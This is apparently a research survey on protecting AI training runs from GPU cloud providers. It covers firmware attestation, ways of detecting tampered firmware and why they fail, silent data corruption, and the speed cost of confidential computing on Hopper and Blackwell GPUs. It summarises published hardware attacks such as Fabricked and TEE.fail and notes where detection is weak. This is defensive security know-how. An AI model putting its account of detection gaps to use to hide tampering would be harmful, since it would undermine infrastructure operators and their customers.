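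CENSUS also found that Intel could derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore sign a false report that would pass the certificate checks, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. CENSUS told Intel about a bug in its verification service. The bug gave customers a more practical reason to compare the service's results with the original evidence.

The tests date from April 2025 and used preview machines, so some of the practical problems may be gone. Intel now offers the combined check on some clouds. The dependence on Intel's signing keys is part of the design and would be harder to remove.

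### Can anyone check the manufacturer?

NVIDIA writes and signs the GPU's firmware, publishes its reference values and decides when to revoke them. Attestation can therefore reveal changes made by a provider, a shipper or a previous customer, but like a signature check, it would miss malicious code added by someone inside NVIDIA. Outsiders also have trouble examining the attestation process. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct it from scattered sources because public specifications were lacking.

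Another company's verifier may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's service normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's result in its own, so it can't complete the check if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Intel also offers a local verifier, but that still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced another tool that collects evidence and sends it to NVIDIA for verification.

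A third-party verifier can still help by applying a stricter policy and keeping its own records, which would make it harder for NVIDIA to change a result later unnoticed. NVIDIA's file formats make third-party verification harder than necessary. According to the IETF page, the ConnectX-7 file places its signing certificate where a verifier may have trouble finding it. The file also lacks a standard product identifier, so another company's verifier would have to create one.

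Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. It measures the first firmware to run and gives the chip an identity for signing attestations. Outside researchers can inspect its circuit design and firmware for flaws. But a customer can't easily confirm that the finished chip matches the published design, and the rest of the device's firmware can remain secret.

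OCP S.A.F.E., a review programme from the Open Compute Project, covers some of that remaining firmware. A manufacturer hires an approved security firm to examine the firmware's source code, and the firm publishes a short report with the hash of the version it reviewed. If that hash corresponds to an attested measurement, the customer knows that someone outside the manufacturer has examined the firmware on its machine. The reviewers could still miss a flaw, and a new firmware version needs another review.

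In a 2021 draft, Andersen and Edery, who worked at Google and NVIDIA, also described security badges for openness. A silver badge required the manufacturer to show its source code to customers, and a gold badge required it to publish the code and obtain formal certification. Publishing code helps most when others can build it and get the same hash, as CENSUS did with Intel's signing program, because the customer then has a reference value without having to trust the manufacturer.

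## Which compromises can a provider detect?

A provider can find firmware with known flaws fairly easily, because it only has to check version numbers against the manufacturers' security notices. It can find altered firmware only by using a method that doesn't rely on that firmware to report on itself. Malicious firmware with a valid signature and chips that someone has tampered with internally would probably escape most routine checks. No GPU cloud has published a detection rate for any of these compromises, so the table shows what each method could detect in principle.

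| Compromise | Version inventory | Reading and hashing flash memory | Boot-time attestation | Management-network monitoring | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable firmware | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes**, with a minimum version | Only attempts to exploit it | No |
| Altered firmware | No | **Yes**, if the firmware can't interfere | **Yes**, on parts that supply measurements | Only if it causes unusual traffic | No |
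| Changed settings or added BMC accounts | No | In part | In part | **Often**, if the change came over the network | No |
| Malicious but validly signed firmware | No | Only if it isn't an official release | Only if it isn't an official release | Only if it causes unusual traffic | No |
| Added physical part | Only if it identifies itself | No | Only if it changes measured firmware | Only if it uses that network | **Sometimes** |
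| Tampered chip | No | No | Only if it lacks a genuine key | Only if it uses that network | Only in a laboratory |

### Version inventories

A version inventory lists the firmware on every server, usually with data from the BMC or the operating system. Comparing this list with versions known to have flaws works well because genuine firmware should report its version correctly. Nanos and colleagues offer a free tool that makes this kind of comparison for the software on a cluster.

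The list can still have gaps. According to *Hardware Management, Automation, Provisioning & Monitoring for Neoclouds* (2025), an unsigned online overview, the firmware version is an optional field in Redfish, the standard interface to BMCs. A server can therefore comply with Redfish without reporting its firmware versions.

Altered firmware can report the expected version, as the iLOBleed implant did. Malicious firmware with a valid signature would look like any other release.

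Settings and BMC accounts have no version number, so the provider has to export them separately and compare them with an approved list. A compromised BMC could leave the attacker's account out of the export. An extra network card would normally appear in the server's hardware list, but a small chip soldered to a wire would not. A tampered chip can report the same model and version as a genuine one.

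### Reading the flash memory

A more direct method is to copy the contents of a flash chip, compute a hash and compare it with the hash of the manufacturer's release. This identifies old versions exactly and reveals any change to the code. It can also expose malicious firmware that an attacker signed with the manufacturer's stolen key, because its hash would differ from the official one. It would miss malicious code that someone inside the manufacturer added to the official release, because the hashes would match.

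The provider can't check the whole flash chip against one hash. *Asset*, a page from a guide to UEFI security, notes that flash memory holds data such as UEFI settings as well as code. These settings differ between servers and change in normal use, so the provider has to compare them one by one. BMC accounts may also be in flash, but to check them the provider needs to know how the BMC's manufacturer stores them.

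The biggest difficulty is that a compromised component may control the data used to check it. If the provider reads a BMC's firmware through the BMC itself, an altered BMC could return a clean copy. The provider can reduce this problem by checking the firmware with a separate chip or device.

| Way of checking | What the provider has to trust | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| A tool in the operating system | The operating system and the motherboard firmware | Usually none |
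| A request to the BMC | The BMC's current firmware | Usually none |
| An external root-of-trust chip | That chip, its firmware and its keys | A restart |
| A reader clipped to the flash chip | The reader and the technician | The server is off and open |

An external root of trust checks firmware before it runs, so altered firmware cannot interfere with the check. This adds little downtime between customers, when the provider has to restart the server anyway. During a training run, however, restarting one server can stop the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a conventional training job of that size takes Meta up to 10 minutes. If all 100,000 GPUs stopped for that long, the customer would lose about 16,700 GPU-hours. It makes more sense to check servers after a fault has already stopped the job.

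The root-of-trust chip covers only the flash memory connected to it, and an attacker can sometimes get around it, as one of the Supermicro flaws showed.

Reading the flash with a clip-on device doesn't depend on any firmware in the server, but a technician has to turn the server off and open it. If this takes an hour, the provider loses eight GPU-hours of rental per server, and one technician would need about 25 working weeks to check 1,000 servers. The technician may be able to reach the motherboard's flash but not the memory inside a GPU module or drive.

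A provider could check a random sample instead. If a fraction *p* of a large fleet has altered firmware and the provider checks *n* servers, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the servers are altered, checking 50 gives about a 40% chance of finding one, and checking 300 gives about 95%. Sampling is therefore useful against an attack on a whole shipment, but it would probably miss an attack on one customer's server.

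Reading the flash chip does little to detect altered hardware. Hudson's demonstration device changed the BMC's firmware on its way from the flash chip, so the chip still held a genuine copy. A tampered processor can also run genuine firmware.

### Attestation, network monitoring and physical inspection

Boot-time attestation can detect the same altered code that flash reading does without anyone opening the server, but only on components that supply measurements. The TPM's start-up record covers some settings but would not normally include a new BMC account. Like flash reading, attestation would miss malicious code in an official release.

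Attestation can expose a counterfeit chip that lacks a key certified by the manufacturer, but not a genuine chip that someone has modified without disturbing its key. An added part would affect the attestation result only if it changed firmware before the root of trust measured it.

Monitoring the management network gives the provider evidence from outside the server. A switch can record that a BMC has contacted an unfamiliar address or received a large file outside a maintenance period. An attacker who controls the BMC can't delete these records without also compromising the switch. But Redfish connections are normally encrypted, so the provider may also need the BMC's logs to know whether somebody created an account or changed a setting.

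A customer with root can sometimes add a BMC account from inside the server, as the Cloudborne researchers did, without sending anything over this network. An implant can also send no traffic or use another connection. Monitoring could reveal an attempt to exploit a known flaw, but not that a server has the flaw.

A technician can find an extra card or cable by comparing the server with a reference photograph or an identical server. Small parts are harder to find, especially beneath other components. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes a check in which the manufacturer supplies a signed record of the device's attributes. The buyer compares the record with the device on delivery and can repeat the check later. This could reveal a substituted module with a different serial number, but it would miss an added chip that doesn't identify itself. Finding changes inside a chip would usually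 take laboratory equipment and might destroy the chip.

### NIST's three duties

Detection is one of three duties in the main US guidelines on firmware security, known as SP 800-193. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, describes how manufacturers can protect firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from attacks. A 2017 draft, also by Regenscheid, defines the duties in more detail:

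- **Protect:** keep firmware code and critical data intact, for example by checking that updates are authentic.
- **Detect:** find out when firmware code or critical data has become corrupted.
- **Recover:** restore the code and data to a sound state.

On some Intel servers, BIOS Guard and signed updates protect the motherboard firmware, and Boot Guard helps detect changes to it. If the firmware is corrupt, the server can load a signed recovery copy, according to *Signed Recovery*, another page from the UEFI guide.

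According to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, the SP 800-193 guidelines cover BMCs, drives, network controllers and GPUs as well as the motherboard, and call for changed firmware to be detected before a device runs it. AMI says a "protected" platform only has to meet the guidelines on roots of trust and protection. A "recoverable" platform must detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" one must meet all the guidelines. Providers therefore shouldn't assume that equipment advertised as "protected" under SP 800-193 detects altered firmware.

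Regenscheid wrote the guidelines mainly for manufacturers, though buyers can use them to choose equipment. The provider still has to turn on the protections and collect the alerts. If a server repairs its firmware automatically and nobody reads the log, the provider may never learn that someone had changed the firmware.

### Why performance data is weak evidence

Providers monitor GPU speed, temperature, memory errors and network traffic. Malicious firmware could slow a GPU or change its results, but ordinary faults often do the same. Firmware that only copies data might not noticeably affect speed or results.

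Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. A firmware bug switched some drives to read-only mode, which an investigator could easily mistake for sabotage.

Silent data corruption, in which a processor produces wrong results without a hardware warning, is the fault that looks most like tampering. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3. In the newer 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical errors together caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5%. The second figure covers a broader category, so it isn't clear that silent corruption has become more common.

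Meta traced the 37 interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a model with two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and a deliberate change to the weights could have looked the same.

Most suspicious results were false alarms when Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company's system repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one corrupted step in every 6,700.

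Many of these faults come from chips that were defective when they left the factory or became defective soon afterwards. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. At that rate, a cluster of 32,000 GPUs would contain about 32 such chips. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified.

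Operators often replace a faulty chip without finding out what was wrong with it. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to manufacturers for detailed analysis, and the manufacturers can't reproduce the fault in 36% of those. A provider could therefore replace a tampered chip as faulty without discovering the tampering.

ByteDance also prioritises resuming training quickly over diagnosing failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's system identified 38,236 failures with clear error signals and 5,948 without them over three months. When the cause is hard to find, the system may remove a whole group of suspect machines. In one case of silent corruption, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines.

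The source is even harder to find because GPUs in a training job regularly combine their results, so an error on one machine soon reaches the others (Wang, 2026, *SCOUT*). Wang proposes giving several GPUs identical work and looking for one whose result differs from the majority. Meta uses a similar comparison on its AMD GPUs and automatically removes a server when the result from one of its GPUs differs from the rest. This method catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's health tool, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Google is adding protection to the chips themselves, starting with its Ironwood processor, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

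These comparisons can identify the machine that produced a wrong result, but they can't show whether a defect or an attacker caused it. If an attacker had altered most of the GPUs in the same way, the healthy ones would look faulty. A neocloud renting out bare metal normally can't run such comparisons, because the training job belongs to the customer.

An operator outside the job may not have data distinctive enough to predict even ordinary failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. Lablup examined 751 measurements around 10 GPU failures and found none that consistently stood out across failure types. Operators noticed slow servers only after comparing the speeds of separate training sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Performance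 data is therefore better for choosing which servers to examine than for deciding whether someone has tampered with them.

### What providers say they do

Public information on neoclouds' detection programmes comes mostly from the providers and their suppliers. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) reports that the company's security "begins at boot" with firmware attestation through SPDM, and that the company isolates its BMC networks. CoreWeave doesn't specify which components the attestation covers, what happens when a component fails it, or whether customers can see the results.

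At least part of CoreWeave's programme appears unfinished. In a separate post on its security architecture, CoreWeave describes a system in development that will extend verification across GPUs, DPUs and CPUs "when complete". In 2026, the company advertised for a *Staff Security Engineer, Firmware Security* to design measured boot and attestation for servers, BMCs and accelerators, and to build tools to inventory firmware and enforce approved versions across the fleet. The advert suggests that this work was unfinished, though CoreWeave may already do some of it.

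Eclypsium has published a case study of an unnamed AI cloud company that uses its product. The product scans UEFI firmware, GPUs and other components, records an approved baseline and sends an alert when something changes. The cloud company also uses it to confirm that servers run approved "gold" copies of their firmware. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document for the US military, advertises checks before and after each GPU lease and a database of more than 15 million known-good firmware images.

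A change alert is useful only if the baseline was clean. If a supplier delivered a server with altered firmware, a baseline taken on arrival would record that firmware as normal unless the provider also compared it with a trusted copy. Eclypsium doesn't explain how its scanner avoids relying on data from a compromised component. It also gives no figures on how often the scanner detects altered firmware, misses it or raises a false alarm.

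| Practice | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| SPDM checks at CoreWeave | CoreWeave says it performs them; no published test results |
| Wider attestation at CoreWeave | CoreWeave describes it as in development |
| Firmware scans at an unnamed AI cloud | Eclypsium, which sells the scanner, says the cloud uses them |
| Old versions and open management networks at neoclouds | Nanos and colleagues tested for them from outside |
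| Detection of deliberately altered firmware at neoclouds | No published test with a detection rate |

Since Cloudborne, Demirkapi has reportedly demonstrated UEFI and BMC compromises on rented bare metal, and a backdoor that survived operating-system reinstalls, in *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a talk at the DEF CON 33 hacking conference. The available account is a machine-written summary, so these claims still need to be verified, and it gives no figures on how often providers noticed.

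An outside tester could measure a provider's detection rate by making harmless changes to the firmware on randomly chosen servers without telling the staff who monitor them. The tester might have to write directly to the flash chips, since modern servers should reject an unsigned update. A provider that missed 10% of such changes would have about a 4% chance of catching all 30 in a test of 30 servers. The result would apply only to the kinds of changes tested.

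### How Amazon's and Google's hardware differs

Amazon says its Nitro security chip controls access to the motherboard's flash memory and prevents the main processor from changing the firmware there. A customer with root access to one of Amazon's bare-metal servers should therefore be unable to rewrite that firmware. Google's Titan chip checks start-up firmware and gives each server a cryptographic identity, which lets Google's other systems confirm that the server is genuine.

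Many of the standard servers that neoclouds buy also have root-of-trust chips, but each server maker has its own version. *Hardware Management, Automation, Provisioning & Monitoring for Neoclouds* lists SPDM support from Dell, HPE and Lenovo but only partial support from Supermicro, whose servers many neoclouds use. A provider with several makes of server has to configure and monitor each maker's version separately, whereas Amazon and Google can design the security chip, firmware and monitoring to work together.

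Custom chips wouldn't catch every problem in the table, such as malicious firmware that an insider at Amazon or Google had signed as an official release. NVIDIA GPUs in those companies' servers also still run NVIDIA's firmware. Nitro has had more outside scrutiny than most neocloud systems. The security firm NCC Group reviewed its design in 2023 and found no gaps in Amazon's claims that Amazon staff cannot access customers' data on Nitro servers, but the review did not measure how often Nitro catches altered firmware.

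## Can a training run be protected from the provider itself?

Confidential computing can protect a training run from most of what a provider's administrators could do to it. In the newest tests, it made training 11% to 24% slower on a server with eight recent GPUs. Protecting a run that spans many servers is much harder. The protection also doesn't hold against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.

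### Whom the customer still has to trust

On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor's administrator can read the memory of any virtual machine (VM) on that server. Confidential computing is designed to protect a VM even if the provider's administrators, hypervisor and host operating system are all hostile. The customer works inside a confidential VM, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU.

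*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker that NVIDIA's design has to withstand. This attacker may control the start-up firmware and the BMC, intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU, rewrite the GPU's firmware, or move the GPU to another VM. A provider can do nearly all of these things to its own servers.

The customer still has to trust the companies that make the processor and GPU, as well as the software inside its own VM. NVIDIA's design also doesn't protect against denial of service or "sophisticated physical attacks" (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), so the provider can still stop the run by cutting the power.

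Data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, because the GPU has to calculate with it. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected part of that memory, and the memory chips sit inside the same sealed package as the processor. The GPU also blocks the BMC from accessing customer data, leaving it only basic health readings.

### A batch of data, step by step

Suppose a customer keeps its training data in the provider's storage. The customer encrypted the data before uploading it, and the key is on a server that the provider does not control. A batch of this data would then take the following route:

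1. The provider's host starts the confidential VM. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and measures its start-up software.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the VM, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
3. The VM sends the customer's key server one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU.
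4. The key server checks both reports. If they pass, it releases the data key to the VM.
5. The VM reads the encrypted data from storage, decrypts it in protected memory and assembles a batch.
6. The VM encrypts the batch again with one of the keys it shares with the GPU. It places the result in a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the provider can read.
7. The GPU copies the batch, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it into protected memory and trains on it.
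8. Results return to the VM by the same route. The VM encrypts each checkpoint with a customer key before writing it to storage.

The fourth step keeps the provider from getting the data key. The VM puts a hash of its public key in the processor's report, much as it did with a certificate in CENSUS's test. The key server then sends:

message to the VM = encrypt(VM's public key, data key)

Without that hash, the provider could forward a genuine report together with its own public key, and the key server would send the data key to the provider.

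As a second check, NVIDIA's design prevents the GPU from running customer programs until attestation succeeds. But software inside the VM decides whether attestation has succeeded, so an altered VM could approve an unsuitable GPU. The key server's check is safer because the server is outside the VM and under the customer's control.

The encryption between the VM and the GPU also detects tampering. Each message carries an authentication tag, which stops matching if someone changes the message. Both ends count messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker resends.

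Moving an encrypted batch of text to the GPU takes very little time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured large encrypted transfers to a GPU at close to 10 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a batch of four million tokens (word fragments), at four bytes each, would take less than two milliseconds to transfer, while a training step in their tests took several seconds or more.

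### What many-GPU training adds

In the simplest kind of multi-GPU training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. It calculates gradients, which determine how to change the weights, and the GPUs then exchange and sum their gradients in a collective operation called an all-reduce. An attacker who reads this traffic could learn about the data and the model. Other arrangements also send parts of the weights between GPUs.

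Inside a server, the GPUs exchange this data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, though this reduces its speed. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, all-reduce ran at 156 gigabytes a second with protection and 185 without it, a loss of about 16%, although the paper lists it as 10%. Small messages between GPUs took about four times as long with protection.

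Links between servers are a bigger problem. Training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the destination GPU. Many clusters give each GPU a network card carrying up to 50 gigabytes a second. If the encrypted path to the processor carries only 10, traffic between servers could move at no more than a fifth of the usual speed, even before any slowdown from the VMs encrypting it for the network.

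A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and network card join the VM's protected environment and exchange data directly again. The processor, both devices and their software must all support it, and Asad and Grunseid report that this support was not yet available on their system.

Checkpoints are less of a problem because the job saves them only occasionally. A checkpoint for a model with 41 billion parameters might need 14 bytes per parameter, or 574 gigabytes in total, including the data needed to resume training. Eight GPUs would take between 7 and 20 seconds to move it over their encrypted links, depending on which of the paper's two transfer speeds applied. The customer also has to keep the checkpoint key outside the provider's control and make it available whenever the job restarts.

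When a server fails, its replacement has to pass attestation before it receives any keys. The other servers have to verify it before sending it gradients or weights, because a single unprotected machine in the job could expose the model. The customer needs to automate these checks, since a large job may lose several servers a day. A harmless attestation failure, such as Google Cloud's fault at index 9, could then delay the restart of the whole run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time attestation or starting the VMs adds.

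### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin protect

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on three generations of GPUs, but often announced a feature well before customers could use it.

| Generation | What customers can use | Traffic between GPUs in a server | Announced or limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One GPU, or all eight in a server | Unencrypted | Eight-GPU mode works only on certain air-cooled servers |
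| Blackwell (B200) | One GPU, or up to eight in a server | Encrypted | Direct encrypted links to processors depend on compatible hardware and software |
| Rubin | No confirmed service at a smaller provider | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Protection across a rack of 72 GPUs |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between the GPUs themselves. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic. NVIDIA had accepted that risk in return for speed. The reply added that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board and find equipment able to decode NVLink, the proprietary link between the GPUs.

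Blackwell's encryption arrived in stages. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper described protected eight-GPU servers, but the company's release notes still listed the B200 for single-GPU use only. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on version 595.

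NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at close to normal speed. If this works as described, up to 72 GPUs could exchange data without taking the slow route through the CPUs. A training run on thousands of GPUs would still have to send data between racks.

### How much slower is protected training?

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues estimated how much encrypting the links between Hopper-era GPUs would slow training. NVIDIA had released no driver that could do this, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU. On a single H100, training times with these programs differed from those with NVIDIA's own protection by up to 16% for image models and by an average of 1.3% for language models.

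With four GPUs, encryption made training 8.68 times slower on average. GPT-2 XL, an older language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, was 41.6 times slower. The training software normally sends gradients in many small pieces so that the GPUs can keep calculating during the transfers. Without encryption this saves time, but with encryption the GPUs have to protect and check every piece. The number of these operations in each training step is:

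operations = 4 × all-reduces × (GPUs − 1)

GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, so four GPUs performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown to 3.03×.

These figures are a poor guide to current servers, because Hopper's eight-GPU mode doesn't encrypt the links and Blackwell encrypts them with dedicated hardware. GPT-2 XL was also trained with only one example per GPU at a time, so encryption took up a larger share of the training time than it would have with bigger batches. When Lee and colleagues divided the model between two GPUs instead of giving each a full copy, encryption made training only 21% slower.

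Asad and Grunseid got their newer results by running each model with and without real protection on the same server, which had eight B200s and Intel TDX.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, default settings | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, larger pieces | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL | 3.03 times |
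| Asad and Grunseid, 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 41 billion parameters | 13% (13.95 to 15.8 seconds a step) |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 41 billion parameters | 24% (14.5 to 18.0 seconds) |
| Asad and Grunseid, mixture of experts | Eight B200s | About 43 billion parameters | 11% (2.16 to 2.40 seconds) |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. The slowdown came from encrypted traffic between the GPUs, while the calculations themselves ran at normal speed. The paper's summary gives a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training and omits the 8-bit result. Developers usually choose 8-bit numbers to save time, but in this test they were slightly slower than 16-bit numbers even without protection, so the 24% figure may not apply to a well-tuned 8-bit run.

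For example, a 30-day run on one such server would use 5,760 GPU-hours without protection (8 GPUs × 720 hours). The 16-bit slowdown would add about 760 GPU-hours and delay the run by about four days. The 8-bit slowdown would add about 1,390 GPU-hours and delay it by about a week.

These percentages may not hold for a large cluster, because the tests used only one server. The researchers also work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they report only one result for each training set-up. NVIDIA reported minimal slowdowns in its Blackwell test, but that test measured a model answering requests, not training.

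Confidential mode also makes performance problems harder to investigate. It disables the GPU's detailed performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Before the protected run, engineers can tune the job in NVIDIA's development mode, which turns the counters back on.

### IBM and Ohio State's analysis

In a later version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University looked for data that NVIDIA's design leaves exposed. They studied an H100 in a server with AMD processors by following NVIDIA's open-source driver code and recording the traffic between the VM and the GPU.

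The researchers first checked whether the GPU's firewall hides its control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to manage the chip. They read about four million locations as a hostile host would. With protection off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) with protection on. The researchers could not determine whether those 1,042 were dangerous, because NVIDIA doesn't publish what each register does.

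They then examined six routes for data between the VM and the GPU:

- **Commands to the GPU's management processor:** the VM encrypts the commands but leaves some information about them readable. A hostile host could follow the commands' progress and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them.
- **Memory transfers through that processor:** large transfers take longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal their size.
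- **Reports of memory errors:** the GPU encrypts the reports, but a pointer showing where the next one goes is exposed.
- **Automatic movement of data between processor and GPU memory:** some of the signals that coordinate the work are unprotected.
- **Erasing used memory:** the signals that report completion are unprotected too.
- **Ordinary GPU programs and their data:** the researchers could not reach a verdict, because NVIDIA's software for this route is closed.

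None of the listed weaknesses lets a provider read the weights or training data directly, but the researchers could not judge the route that ordinary training programs use. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the exposed information and disguise the timing. Their tests did not cover encrypted links between GPUs.

### Fabricked: an attack through motherboard firmware

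The VM holds the customer's data and keys before the GPU receives anything. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection therefore doesn't need to attack the GPU.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and altered UEFI firmware on the motherboard, but no physical access. The altered firmware interferes with the processor's protection as the server starts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host can then read and change the VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. A forged report could lead the customer's key server to release the data key.

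AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists four affected series of server processors: EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005. Its summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but three of the four series use older designs. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10. The rating accounts for the risk that an attacker could alter data, but not the risk that they could read it, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' results.

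AMD released fixes for these processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, several months before the disclosure. The fixes reach providers as BIOS updates from the server makers, so a customer worried about its provider has to rely on that provider to install them. But the customer can check that they are installed, because AMD published the minimum firmware version that should appear in each processor's attestation report. The customer can set its key server to reject anything older. AMD's processors derive their signing key partly from the firmware version, so a processor running old firmware should be unable to sign a report as if it were running the fixed version.

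Researchers have since described another attack on the same part of AMD's processors, so customers will have to raise the minimum version as new fixes appear.

### TEE.fail: an attack on the server's memory

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access and control of the host's operating system. The attacker fits a small device between a memory module and the motherboard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes an account that describes the attack as cheap, simple and possible in three minutes.

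Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use, so it affects both Intel TDX and the newest version of AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. They could then pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running GPU work without protection.

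Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Both consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections. NVIDIA's white paper sets the more ambitious goal of preventing devices placed on the connections to DDR memory from leaking data. NVIDIA relies on Intel's and AMD's processors for that protection, and TEE.fail shows that those processors don't provide it.

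A provider that stole the signing key from one server could keep using it long after the attack, until the manufacturer revoked it. The provider could sign false reports that a machine with no protection was secure, and so obtain the customer's data key on that machine.

### When the provider controls the firmware and the building

A provider that owns its data centre has all the access needed for both attacks. Its administrators control the host software and can install motherboard firmware, and its technicians can open the servers.

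| What the provider's staff might do | Does confidential computing stop it? |
|---|---|
| Read the VM's memory through the hypervisor | Yes |
| Read customer data on the GPU through the BMC | Yes, by design |
| Tap the links between GPUs | Yes on Blackwell, no on Hopper |
| Attack an AMD processor with altered firmware (Fabricked) | Only with the fix installed, which the customer should verify |
| Fit a device to the server's memory (TEE.fail) | No |
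| Stop or delay the run | No |

The protection is still valuable, because most threats to a training run don't come from the provider acting as a whole. A remote administrator, or an outsider who had broken into the management network, could not carry out TEE.fail without someone in the building. If the provider rents space from a landlord, the administrators and technicians may work for different companies and would have to cooperate.

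Physical security can reduce the remaining risk. The provider could lock the racks, record everyone who opens a server and require two people to be present. A customer with enough bargaining power could keep its own guard or cameras at the site. But attestation can't confirm that the provider follows these rules, so a customer that distrusts the provider shouldn't rely on confidential computing alone.

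### Which smaller providers offer it?

CoreWeave announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" in October 2026 that is supposed to keep the company out of the customer's chain of trust. It combines existing services with plans:

| Part of the framework | Status in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Customers hold the keys to their stored data | Offered |
| Customers approve staff access to their servers | Offered |
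| Attestation services that can control the release of keys | Offered |
| Encryption of traffic on CoreWeave's backbone network | In use |
| Protection of data in use on processors, GPUs and NVLink | Planned |

A customer can keep its storage keys away from CoreWeave but can't yet fully protect the data during training, because the data is in ordinary memory once the training job receives a key and decrypts it. CoreWeave "intends" to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing to HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU server it expects to receive in the fourth quarter of 2026, and to other hardware. It plans to start with selected bare-metal servers and add Kubernetes later, but gives no date for when the protection will be available.

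On bare metal, a customer could run the hypervisor and create the confidential VM itself, but CoreWeave would still have to turn on the processor's protection in the BIOS and install suitable firmware. The backbone encryption also doesn't solve the problem of protecting traffic between training servers. It protects data travelling across CoreWeave's wider network, and the announcement doesn't mention the fast network inside a cluster.

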